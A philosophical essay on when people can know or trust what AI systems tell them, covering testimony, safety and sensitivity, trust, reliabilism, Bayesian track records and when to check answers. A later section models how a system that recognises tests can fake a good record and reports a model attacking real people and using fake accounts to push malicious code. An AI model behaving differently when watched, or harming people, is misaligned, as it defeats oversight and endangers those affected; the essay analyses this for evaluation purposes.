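Some defenders of the view that testimony passes on knowledge have retreated to a weaker principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require only that the first speaker in the chain know the claim by some means other than testimony. Stella's pupils are not a counterexample to this principle, because the biologists at the start of the chain knew that humans evolved. A chatbot that repeats what pharmacologists discovered is not a counterexample either.

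Carter and Nickel designed a case to refute this principle too. Three physicists share a religious belief that the existence of a certain particle would disprove. One of them observes the particle and submits the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper and confirm the finding by repeating the experiment, but none of the three can bring himself to believe it. Stella, who now teaches physics and shares their religion, presents the result to her class. If her students come to know that the particle exists, they know something that neither Stella nor the physicists know.

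Tyler Burge, who once defended the weaker principle, has replied that in cases like these the members of the chain may know something collectively even if none of them knows it individually. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. Nobody thinks that a thermometer, or the thermometer and its maker together, must know the temperature before someone can learn it from a reading.

AI systems make such cases less far-fetched. Baggio's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists already understood the physical principles and could find shapes in the laboratory, but the calculations were too complex for people and the experiments too slow to cover most proteins. When a biologist learns one of these shapes from AlphaFold, no one knew it before. A defender of the principle can reasonably answer that AlphaFold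 is an instrument, not the first speaker in a chain of testimony. But a defender who gives this answer concedes that people can gain new knowledge from an AI that has none.

### Right 99% of the time

If the speaker needn't know, something else has to separate the patient who learns from a chatbot from one who is merely lucky. Many philosophers look for it in what would have happened if things had been slightly different. They use two conditions in particular:

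- Safety: she could not easily have been wrong. In situations much like the actual one, where she forms the belief by the same method, it is true.
- Sensitivity: if the claim had been false, she would not have believed it by that method.

For example, someone might glance at a clock that stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason to hold it. But if she had looked a minute later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong, so her belief is neither safe nor sensitive, and she doesn't know the time.

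Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly from well-documented facts and invents answers to the other 1% in the same confident tone. It correctly tells the patient that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. Whether she knows this depends on how the chatbot comes to invent answers.

A chatbot's errors may cluster in particular topics. It might answer 900 questions about common medicines without error but invent ten of its answers to 100 questions about obscure ones. It would then be 99% accurate overall, but only 90% accurate about obscure medicines. A patient who believes its answer about a common medicine has a safe belief, since the chatbot would hardly ever go wrong on questions like hers. A patient who asks about an obscure one could easily have received an invented answer, so her belief is not safe even if the answer she got is true.

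The inventions may instead be random, so that every question has a 1% chance of getting an invented answer. Whether she meets the safety condition then depends on its exact wording. If the condition concerns only the belief she actually holds, she meets it, because the medicine's chemistry could not easily have been different and "it interacts" would have been true in any similar situation. She may not meet it if it concerns whatever the method might have led her to believe, because in one run out of a hundred the chatbot might have told her that the combination was harmless.

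Her belief can be sensitive in either case. If the medicine had not interacted, the studies would have shown no interaction, and a chatbot drawing on them would have answered "no". Her belief would not be sensitive if the chatbot had made up an answer that happened to be correct, because it would have given the same answer whatever the studies had found.

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) applies safety to medical AI and argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. One example is a program that seemed to detect Covid in chest X-rays but partly relied on how much space appeared above the patient's shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of training images. A chatbot might take a similar shortcut and answer "yes" whenever someone asks if grapefruit interacts with a medicine whose name ends in "-statin". It would be right about simvastatin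 but wrong about pravastatin, which grapefruit juice hardly affects, so a patient who relied on its answer about simvastatin would not know that her medicine interacts with grapefruit.

Vandenburgh also compares AI errors with Alvin Goldman's story of a man driving through countryside full of fake barns. The driver happens to look at one of the few real ones and correctly takes it for a barn, but most philosophers have denied that he knows it is one. The chatbot's inventions are like the fake barns, since the user can't tell them from its true statements. However, Goldman's driver is surrounded by fakes, and it is much less clear that he would lack knowledge if only one barn in a hundred were fake.

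Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) set a stricter standard in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They consider a doctor who has evidence that an AI system is reliable but can't see how it reaches its results. They argue that, from the doctor's own perspective, beliefs based on those results could easily be false, so when the stakes are high the doctor doesn't know what the system indicates. This makes the safety of a belief depend on what the person can rule out as well as on how the system behaves. Such a demanding standard raises the question of why it wouldn't also prevent doctors from knowing things through laboratory tests whose chemistry they have forgotten.

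### A ticket that will almost certainly lose

A woman who holds one of a million lottery tickets should be 99.9999% confident that it will lose. Yet most people would say that she doesn't know it will lose before the draw. If she then reads the winning number in a newspaper, she does know, even if the newspaper misprints one number in ten thousand. Her new evidence leaves a greater chance of error than her old evidence did. Knowledge therefore can't just be true belief with credence above some threshold.

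One possible explanation is that her belief is neither safe nor sensitive. It is unsafe because the winning ball might easily have been hers, and insensitive because she would have been just as sure of losing if it had been. The table applies the same tests to a patient who started with a credence of 0.5 and asked the chatbot that is right 99% of the time.

| True belief | Credence | Safe? | Sensitive? |
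|---|---|---|---|
| "My ticket will lose", before the draw | 0.999999 | No | No |
| "It interacts", from an answer based on the studies | 0.99 | Yes, if inventions are rare on such questions | Yes |
| "It interacts", from an invention that happens to be right | 0.99 | No | No |

The patient can't tell which of the last two rows she is in. On these accounts that doesn't matter, because someone can know something without knowing that she knows it.

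This explanation runs into difficulty if, as Vandenburgh suggests, a possibility counts as close when its probability exceeds some threshold. A threshold above 1% would excuse the chatbot's random inventions, but it would also make the lottery belief safe, since the chance of winning is only one in a million. Anyone who wants to grant knowledge to the patient but not the ticket holder therefore needs a different measure of closeness, such as how little would have to change for the belief to be false. *How to Play the Lottery Safely* defends a version of safety intended to handle the problem. Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, replies that people's judgements about lottery beliefs don't consistently follow either safety or sensitivity, and favours explanationism, roughly the view that a person knows something only if its truth helps to explain why she believes it. The patient meets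 this condition too, because the interaction led to the studies, which led to the text on which developers trained the chatbot, which led to its "yes". The ticket holder doesn't meet it, because the fact that the ticket will lose doesn't help to explain why she expects it to lose.

So a known error rate doesn't by itself make believing a chatbot's answer like believing that a lottery ticket will lose. People learn from newspapers, doctors and friends, all of whom are sometimes wrong. Vandenburgh would resist the comparison, because he says we shouldn't trust a person who states known facts 90% of the time and deliberately makes up the rest. Most of us would agree about that person, but perhaps because someone who invents at will might do so on any subject and for any reason. The error rate prevents the patient from knowing only if there is a substantial chance that the chatbot would make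 up an answer to her particular question. Otherwise she can still know the answer, though with lower credence.

This answer has an awkward consequence. If she asks 100 questions and each answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Suppose they are all right and she knows each one. It seems that she could then combine them and know that the chatbot made no mistakes, even though she should think it probably made at least one. Some philosophers conclude that she never knew the individual answers. Others conclude that a person can know each of several claims without knowing that they are all true.

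### Does she need a reason to trust the chatbot?

Safety and sensitivity concern the source and its surroundings, but philosophers also disagree about what the hearer must contribute. Defenders of Positive Reasons are called reductionists because they reduce testimony to perception, memory and inference. On their view, the hearer perceives what the speaker says, remembers that such speakers are usually right and infers that this one is too. Defenders of Presumptive Right, or non-reductionists, treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like eyesight.

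Reductionists differ over what the reasons must show. Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. But nobody has checked more than a tiny part of what others have told them, and "testimony" covers everything from physics to a friend's taste in music. Local reductionists require only evidence about this speaker on this kind of subject. This requirement makes it hard to explain how a traveller can learn the way to her hotel from a stranger, or how a three-year-old can learn anything from his parents.

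Local reductionism's demands are easier to meet with a chatbot than with a stranger, since a user can ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and check the answers. If a chatbot were wrong 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly (0.99³⁰⁰). A user who saw it do so would have decent evidence that its error rate on such questions was below 1%. But few people test chatbots this way. Most learn how accurate they are from journalists, friends or the developers, and reductionists require a chain of reasons to end in something other than testimony. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new kind of challenge.

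Non-reductionism seems more generous because it gives the patient a default right to believe, but she loses that right if she has a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens her justification. The encyclopedia's notes distinguish doubts that a hearer has from doubts that she ought to have given her evidence. If a user has read a warning that the chatbot sometimes invents references, she has a defeater of the second kind when it gives her a reference, whether or not she thinks about the warning. It is less plausible that the same warning defeats her belief that Paris is the capital of France.

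Lackey defends a compromise in which the hearer needs some reasons of her own, enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. In the patient's case, some experience of the chatbot makes it reasonable for her to believe it, and its actual dependence on the studies makes it reliable. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a 2026 thesis, takes a narrower view, arguing that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier.

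The dispute also affects the argument from counter-closure. If reductionists are right, a hearer always relies on her evidence about the speaker as well as on the speaker's word. She then never believes anything solely on someone's word, so a principle about people who do would apply to no one. Baggio mentions that the principle could avoid this problem if "solely" allowed for ordinary background beliefs about reliability. But on that reading, the patient's background evidence about the chatbot may be what gives her knowledge.

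### Learning a theorem from a machine

These distinctions apply to the 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves nearly 400 papers without any.

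If safety requires only that a belief could not easily have been false, then any belief in a true theorem is safe, even if the believer picked it by tossing a coin, because a true theorem could not have been false. Sensitivity has the same problem because it depends on what she would have believed if the theorem had been false. A useful test must depend on whether her method could easily have led her to believe some other claim that is false.

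A mathematician who read one of the withdrawn papers on 6 October might have missed the wrong sign and believed the result. If someone later proves the result correctly, her belief was true, but she didn't know the result, just as the woman with the stopped clock didn't know the time. Three papers out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the mistakes found within a day, so it can't be used as the error rate of the remaining papers without code.

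Readers of the other papers could learn more than the model's testimony alone could give them, either by working through the argument or by running the code. A mathematician who follows a proof and sees that each step is valid knows the theorem because of the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small program, which is not a language model, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and what came before. Someone who runs the checker, and has read the formal statement closely enough to see that it means what she thinks it means, knows that the theorem is true. She learned this from an instrument, so counter-closure doesn't bear on her case, and it no longer matters that the model might have invented a step.

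She may still know very little about the proof. Three achievements are easy to confuse:

- Knowing that a theorem is true, which can rest entirely on a certificate or on someone's word.
- Knowing its proof, which means being able to go through the argument and see that it is valid.
- Understanding it, which means seeing why the argument works, what each assumption contributes and where else the idea might apply.

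The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November provided all three, though not to the same people. The conjecture implies, roughly, that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. A reader who takes Aaronson's word for this knows that the theorem is true. Even the strictest version of counter-closure allows this, because the people she relies on know it too.

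But someone who saw only the certificate could know that the conjecture was true at a time when nobody understood why. Defenders of the first-link principle can accept this by counting the person who ran the checker as the first link, since she knew the theorem without relying on testimony. They can't say that whatever discovered the proof must have known the theorem first, unless they credit the AI with knowledge.

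Understanding doesn't pass from speaker to hearer as easily as knowledge does. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) distinguishes reliably transmitting truths from reflectively understanding why they are true. The patient can learn from a one-word answer that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. To understand why, she has to grasp that the juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that would normally break down part of the dose, so more of the medicine reaches her blood. She can then work out that an injection of the same medicine, which bypasses the gut, should be affected much less.

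Baggio also rejects, for the same reasons, a version of counter-closure for understanding, on which a hearer can come to understand something solely from a speaker's word only if the speaker understands it. One could also doubt that anyone gains understanding solely from a speaker's word. The experts who went through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had to follow the argument themselves, as they would have if a colleague had written it.

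## What is trust in an AI, and what justifies it?

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trusting a chatbot means having a high credence that it is reliable. People also use the word in other ways. Suppose the patient has been asking the chatbot about her medicines for a year. When she says that she trusts it, she might mean any of four things:

- She has a high credence, say 0.95, that its answers about medicines are reliable.
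- She acts on its answers without checking them.
- She relies on it and also expects it to mean well, or to answer for its mistakes.
- She is confident that it will do what a system of its kind ought to do.

A person's confidence in an AI does not always determine whether she checks its answers. She may be 95% sure that a chatbot is reliable and still read the leaflet that came with her medicine, because a mistake could put her in hospital. Or she may doubt the chatbot but act on its answer because she is in a hurry. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe four physicians who use a diagnostic AI.

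| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy | A trained physician who has learned its error patterns | A careful physician who thinks it is trustworthy only under supervision |
| Has no such belief | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who started work a few days ago and has never used it |

Ferrario and Loi, like the philosopher Annette Baier, treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On this view the trained physician and the enthusiast both trust the AI, but only the trained physician has good grounds. Explaining an AI's outputs may therefore not increase a physician's trust in it, because studying the explanations is a form of monitoring. But the explanations may still give patients a reason to trust the physician and the AI as a team. The patients then trust the AI partly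 because they trust the physician to monitor it.

Most philosophers think trust between people involves more than reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) surveys accounts on which trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill, commitment or moral responsibility. The extra factor explains why people can feel betrayed. The patient would rightly feel betrayed if her doctor hid a drug interaction because the manufacturer was paying him, but only disappointed if her lamp stopped working.

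Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp want an account of trustworthiness that demands more than reliability but doesn't require a machine to have a psychology. They hold that an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its functions. Some functions come from the designers' intentions and others from history. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives benefited people by cutting things. When the two sources conflict, the function that comes from history takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It works exactly as its designers planned, but it isn't trustworthy, because people keep using such programs to find tumours.

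Suppose the patient's chatbot has data on interactions between medicines but none on food, and answers "no" whenever someone asks whether a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. She is 95% sure that the chatbot is reliable and never checks its answers, so she trusts it in the sense of high credence and in the sense of not monitoring. She doesn't trust it in the sense that involves goodwill, because she doesn't expect it to care about her. If she is also confident that it does what a medical chatbot ought to do, she is mistaken, even though it works as designed.

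Simion and Kelp's account also explains why different systems need different virtues. A credit-scoring program should explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores, while a layperson may learn little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis. The account is harder to apply to general chatbots, which are new and have many uses. If people keep using a chatbot partly because it flatters them, Simion and Kelp have to say why flattery isn't one of its functions. They could answer that a function must benefit users, but people may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

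### Can people trust machines, or only rely on them?

Some philosophers, including Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley, argue that nobody can trust an AI:

1. Trust is reliance plus an expectation of goodwill or moral responsibility.
2. AI systems have no goodwill and can't bear moral responsibility.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them.

Ryan recommends replacing the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also argues against talk of trust, because companies could use it to shift blame from themselves to their products.

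One reply is that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency. Georg Starke and colleagues compare them to a Berlin key, which helps keep a door locked because its owner can't remove it from the lock until they have locked the door. But we wouldn't hold the key responsible for a burglary, so this kind of agency doesn't supply the responsibility that the argument requires.

Other philosophers place the responsibility with people. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who lets an AI settle a question gives it limited authority and expects it to work as it should, and that the developers are obliged to meet that expectation. Margit Sutrop goes further and holds that people who say they trust an AI really trust the people behind it. This makes sense if a company has sold the patient an untested product, but less sense if the system has learned from data to make a mistake that no developer could have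 foreseen.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, challenges the first premise, which comes from theories of human relationships and needs justification when applied to machines. Accounts of trust based on goodwill have trouble even with people. In Richard Holton's example, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust the victim.

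Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a person trusts a system more if she spends less effort monitoring it, or if she expects to gain more from relying on it. Suppose Bob, a lung specialist, is as good as his colleagues at accepting an AI's correct readings of X-rays and rejecting its wrong ones. But he studies its documentation closely, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the AI as appropriately as his colleagues do, but with less trust.

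Durán and Pozzi argue against an earlier version of this view. They say people often rely on things without monitoring them, so a lack of monitoring can't be what turns reliance into trust. Ferrario can now accept this point, since on the newer view all reliance involves some trust. But the newer view then implies that people trust their lamps, which is what those who think trust is reliance plus an extra factor wanted to deny. Monitoring can also be a poor guide to someone's attitude. If hospital rules require Bob to check every result, his checks don't show that he doubts the system. Ferrario therefore also counts Bob's confidence in the system, so the account again includes credence.

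The argument against trusting machines is a good reason for the patient not to expect goodwill from a chatbot that has none. But she still needs evidence to judge how confident to be in its answers, whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance.

### When is confidence in a system justified?

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) applies reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. In this account, a system's trustworthiness combines several measurable properties, such as accuracy, fairness and security, and it changes over time. For example, a doctor may be confident that a program for reading X-rays is technically dependable because it has run for months without interruption, but doubt its accuracy because it recently mislabelled some images.

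Suppose the developer sets a minimum standard and installs copies of the program in 100 hospitals. A year later, each copy has a 90% chance of still meeting the standard. Ferrario calls a doctor's credence that her copy is trustworthy "vindicated" if it equals this objective probability, 0.9. Since few people will get the figure exactly right, a process of assessment counts as reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of credences for which

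|c − r| ≤ ε,

where c is the credence, r is the objective probability and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. A credence is justified if and only if a reliable process of assessment caused it.

For example, let ε be 0.05. One doctor tests the program on old cases with known diagnoses, using a method that usually brings doctors within 0.05 of the right figure. This time it gives her a credence of 0.82, which is justified but inaccurate. A second doctor settles on 0.90 because she likes the interface, and her credence is accurate by luck. A low credence can also be justified if the doctor's method reliably detects bad systems.

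The main difficulty is deciding what value r should have. If 90 of the 100 copies still meet the standard, but only six of the ten that nobody has retrained do, a doctor with one of those ten could take r to be 0.9 or 0.6. Ferrario suggests that researchers estimate r from a system's history, including its retraining and malfunctions, but this leaves open how much of the history to include.

Researchers also can't observe r directly, but they could compare each doctor's credence with whether her copy turned out to meet the standard. They should use the Brier score, which Ferrario mentions as an alternative, because the plain gap between credence and outcome rewards exaggerated credences.

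### A good record and a wrong diagnosis

Computational reliabilism concerns the reliability of the AI rather than that of a person's assessment of it. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed the view in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a program's results without knowing how it reaches them, if it gives good results most of the time.

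Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence for this: technical performance, including validation tests; use of established scientific knowledge and methods; and debate among scientists about the results. When a system from the company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients. The team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. Such scrutiny can support a result even if nobody has traced the system's calculations. The main alternative is to look inside the system, but this often requires a second program to explain the first, and someone then has to show that the explanation is accurate.

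In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario objects that computational reliabilism risks circularity. On this view, results are trustworthy because a reliable system produced them, and a system is reliable because it tends to produce trustworthy results. For a diagnosis, we can avoid this circularity by requiring the results to be true. But truth doesn't cover the fairness and security that many people also expect from a trustworthy system.

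Durán and Pozzi raise a more troubling objection. Suppose a program's cancer diagnoses usually match those of specialists, but it tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. Computational reliabilism still counts the program as reliable. But it is unclear how the program's general record could have justified her doctor in believing this result, or whether he may keep relying on the program.

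A reliabilist can answer that justified beliefs are sometimes false. If the program is right in 95% of cases, its record supports a credence of 0.95 in a given result. The doctor should expect about 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and one more error barely changes the record.

This answer is sound only if the doctor knows nothing that distinguishes his patient from the other cases. Suppose the program correctly diagnoses 99% of common cancers and 59% of a rare type, which makes up a tenth of cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59, or 95%. If the doctor is asking whether his patient has the rare type, the overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use.

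But he can't narrow the group indefinitely, because in a group that contains only this patient's scan, the program is either always right or always wrong. Buijsman (2023) discusses this general problem in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised basing probabilities on the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. Doctors can follow this advice only if developers publish accuracy figures for different kinds of patient.

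### Frequencies and prior beliefs

Logicians draw a related distinction between trusting a system in general and accepting one of its outputs. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero imagine a program that identifies wolves in pictures. It has done well in tests but labels a Siberian husky a wolf. An ordinary user accepts the label, while an experienced dog trainer rejects it.

Petrolo and colleagues say that both people have "trust₁" because they have evidence that the program behaves as they expect. Over enough tests, the frequency of correct labels is acceptably close to the expected frequency. Only the ordinary user has "trust₂", which also requires the output to be compatible with what the person already believes. Petrolo and colleagues associate trust₁ with frequentist statistics, which treats probabilities as long-run frequencies, and trust₂ with Bayesian statistics,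 which allows for prior beliefs.

A frequentist might test a program that is supposed to be 95% accurate by giving it 100 pictures, and find that it gets 90 right. If its accuracy is 95%, the chance of a result this bad or worse is about 3%. Many researchers would take that as evidence that the program falls short. But it doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the program is 95% accurate. Working out that probability requires a prior.

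Trust₂ is cruder than a full Bayesian calculation, because an output is either compatible with a person's background beliefs or not. Suppose the program labels 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies as wolves. A "wolf" label then has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the ordinary user's credence that the animal is a wolf from 0.5 to 0.95 but the trainer's only from 0.001 to about 0.02, so the trainer can give the label as much weight as the user does and still reject it.

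### Turning a track record into a credence

A Bayesian can describe uncertainty about a system's accuracy, x, with a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1),

and its mean is a / (a + b). If the system then gets s answers right and f wrong, the probability of that record is proportional to x^s × (1 − x)^f. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the new distribution is also a Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. Its mean is

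(a + s) / (a + b + s + f),

which is also the credence that the next answer will be right.

Suppose the patient starts with a = 2 and b = 1, the mildly trusting distribution 2x from the example of Olsson's model. She checks 20 of the chatbot's answers with a pharmacist, and 19 are right. Her credence that the next answer will be right rises from 0.67 to 21/23, or 0.91. A sceptical friend starts with a = 2 and b = 8 and sees the same record.

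| | Before any checks | After 19 right out of 20 | After 190 right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sceptical friend | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The longer record brings them closer together and makes the patient surer that the chatbot is accurate. After 20 answers, she should be 66% confident that it is more than 90% accurate, and after 200, about 99% confident.

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist is always right, that the chatbot is equally likely to be right on every question, and that its errors are independent. If the developer replaces the model, the old record may no longer apply.

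Evidence from general tests needs care because it can outweigh a user's own checks. Suppose the patient reads that the chatbot got 900 of 1,000 exam questions right, and gives each one the same weight as a question she asked herself. If it then gets ten of her 20 questions about medicines wrong, her credence in its next answer falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. If she had given the exam the weight of ten questions instead of 1,000 (a = 9 and b = 1), it would have fallen to 0.63.

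Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, found a related problem in their working program, which estimates both a user's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness, and responds when the gap between them is too large. In trials with hiring, financial and legal tasks, the program's estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task.

### When the system may recognise the test

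A track record is also misleading if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. An AI system could in principle do something similar without anyone having programmed it to.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI is trustworthy in the sense that it never hides its mistakes from doctors. The AI passes 20 tests. To work out what this shows, assume that:

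- A trustworthy system passes every test.
- An untrustworthy system misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none that it does.
- An untrustworthy system recognises each test with probability q, and the results of different tests are independent.
- The testers notice all misbehaviour.

An untrustworthy system then passes a test with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. The likelihood ratio of 20 clean tests, in favour of trustworthiness, is

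[2 / (1 + q)]²⁰.

| Share of tests recognised, q | Likelihood ratio of 20 clean tests | Credence in trustworthiness, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 315 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

Twenty clean results give the hospital a likelihood ratio of about a million to one if an untrustworthy system would recognise none of the tests. If it would recognise 90% of them, the hospital needs about 270 clean results to reach the same ratio. This assumes that the tests are independent. If they all share a feature that gives them away, and there is a 90% chance that an untrustworthy system would notice it and recognise every test, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, however many tests the AI passes. In either case, a failure is still strong evidence that the system is untrustworthy, because on these assumptions only an untrustworthy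 system can fail.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch an AI's misbehaviour are weakening. Suppose testers find that, in 96% of cases, a model considers that it might be in an evaluation.

It would be wrong to use 0.96 as q in the formula, which assumes that recognising a test always makes an untrustworthy system behave well. A real model might consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it, or believe it and act no differently. A trustworthy model might also notice that a scenario looks artificial. And the 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspected one in 96% of real conversations too, and always behaved well when it did, it would behave well in at least 96% of them.

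A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking misbehaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

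XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Good test results alone can't settle the question, because both explanations predict them. Testers could compare scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look. If a model behaves equally well in all of them, suspecting a test probably makes little difference to its behavior. If it behaves worse in the more realistic ones, its good results in the others are weak evidence about how it will behave when a hospital uses it.

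## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI's answer without checking it?

A hospital with good evidence that a system is accurate must still decide which of its answers someone should check. The patient faces the same decision whenever the chatbot answers her. She could follow one of three rules:

- Act on an answer only if she knows it is right.
- Act on it if her credence that it is right exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.
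- Act on it if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss.

To apply the third rule, let p be her credence that the answer is right, G what she gains by acting on a right answer, and L what she loses by acting on a wrong one. If she ignores the answer, she gains and loses nothing. If she relies on it, her expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (L + G).

This is the threshold for outright belief, W / (R + W), applied to action. If L is 100 and G is 20, relying on the answer is better than ignoring it once her credence passes 0.83.

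She can also check the answer first. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals whether the answer is right. She will then act on right answers and drop wrong ones, so her expected gain is pG − c. This is more than she expects from relying unchecked when

(1 − p)L > c.

With L = 100 and c = 3, she should check the answer at p = 0.95, where her expected loss from errors is 5, but not at p = 0.99, where it is 1. The table also uses G = 20.

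| Credence, p | Rely unchecked | Check first | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −88 | −1 | 0 | Ignore |
| 0.90 | 8 | 15 | 0 | Check |
| 0.95 | 14 | 16 | 0 | Check |
| 0.99 | 18.8 | 16.8 | 0 | Rely |

If a user can easily check the answer, the credence she needs to rely on it unchecked rises from 0.83 to 0.97. The higher threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the burden of checking and L is the loss from relying on a wrong answer. If her credence is below 0.15, the answer isn't worth checking. This lower threshold is c/G, where G is the gain from relying on a correct answer. If c were more than about 16.7, she should never check, and the threshold for relying on the answer would return to 0.83.

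Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share d of errors and never rejects a right answer is worth making when (1 − p)dL > c. At p = 0.95, L = 100 and c = 3, a check that catches half the errors reduces her expected loss by only 2.5, so she should skip it. Asking the same chatbot again may catch far fewer errors. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of them checked the chatbot's answers with the same chatbot.

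The rule also works well only if the patient's credence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how often a model is right. If her credence is 0.99 when it should be 0.95, she will skip a check that was worth making.

### A recipe, a drug dose and a legal citation

Suppose a chatbot gives one person a pancake recipe, another the dose of a medicine, and a lawyer a case to cite in court. The figures below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

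| | Credence | Loss if wrong | Expected loss if unchecked | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.90 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drug dose | 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 3 |
| Legal citation | 0.97 | 1,000 | 30 | 3 |

The expected-value rule recommends checking the dose and the citation but trying the recipe without checking it, provided that good pancakes are worth having. A fixed threshold of 0.95 gets all three cases wrong, because it rejects the recipe and lets people act on the other two answers unchecked. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would prevent that, but it would also make the chatbot useless for cooking. However, a hospital can write down a fixed threshold and see whether staff follow it, and such a threshold works reasonably well if the decisions it covers have similar stakes.

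The knowledge rule doesn't fit the recipe case or the dose case well. Someone with a credence of 0.90 that a recipe will work probably doesn't know that it will, but she can reasonably try it. A nurse may know the right dose, because the chatbot drew on the correct studies and could not easily have gone wrong, but she should still look it up.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the cook does know that the recipe will probably work, and acts on that. They can also say that the nurse doesn't know the dose when so much depends on it, much as Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argued about doctors who use opaque systems. But if people may act on known probabilities, and if higher stakes make knowledge harder to get, the rule will lead to nearly the same decisions as the expected-value rule and won't be much of a rival to it.

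The knowledge rule does better with the citation. A lawyer who files a brief tells the court that the case exists, and the judge and the other side will rely on her word. The expected-value rule agrees only if L includes their losses. If she counts only her own risk of being caught, she may find it worthwhile to file a probably fake citation that nobody is likely to look up.

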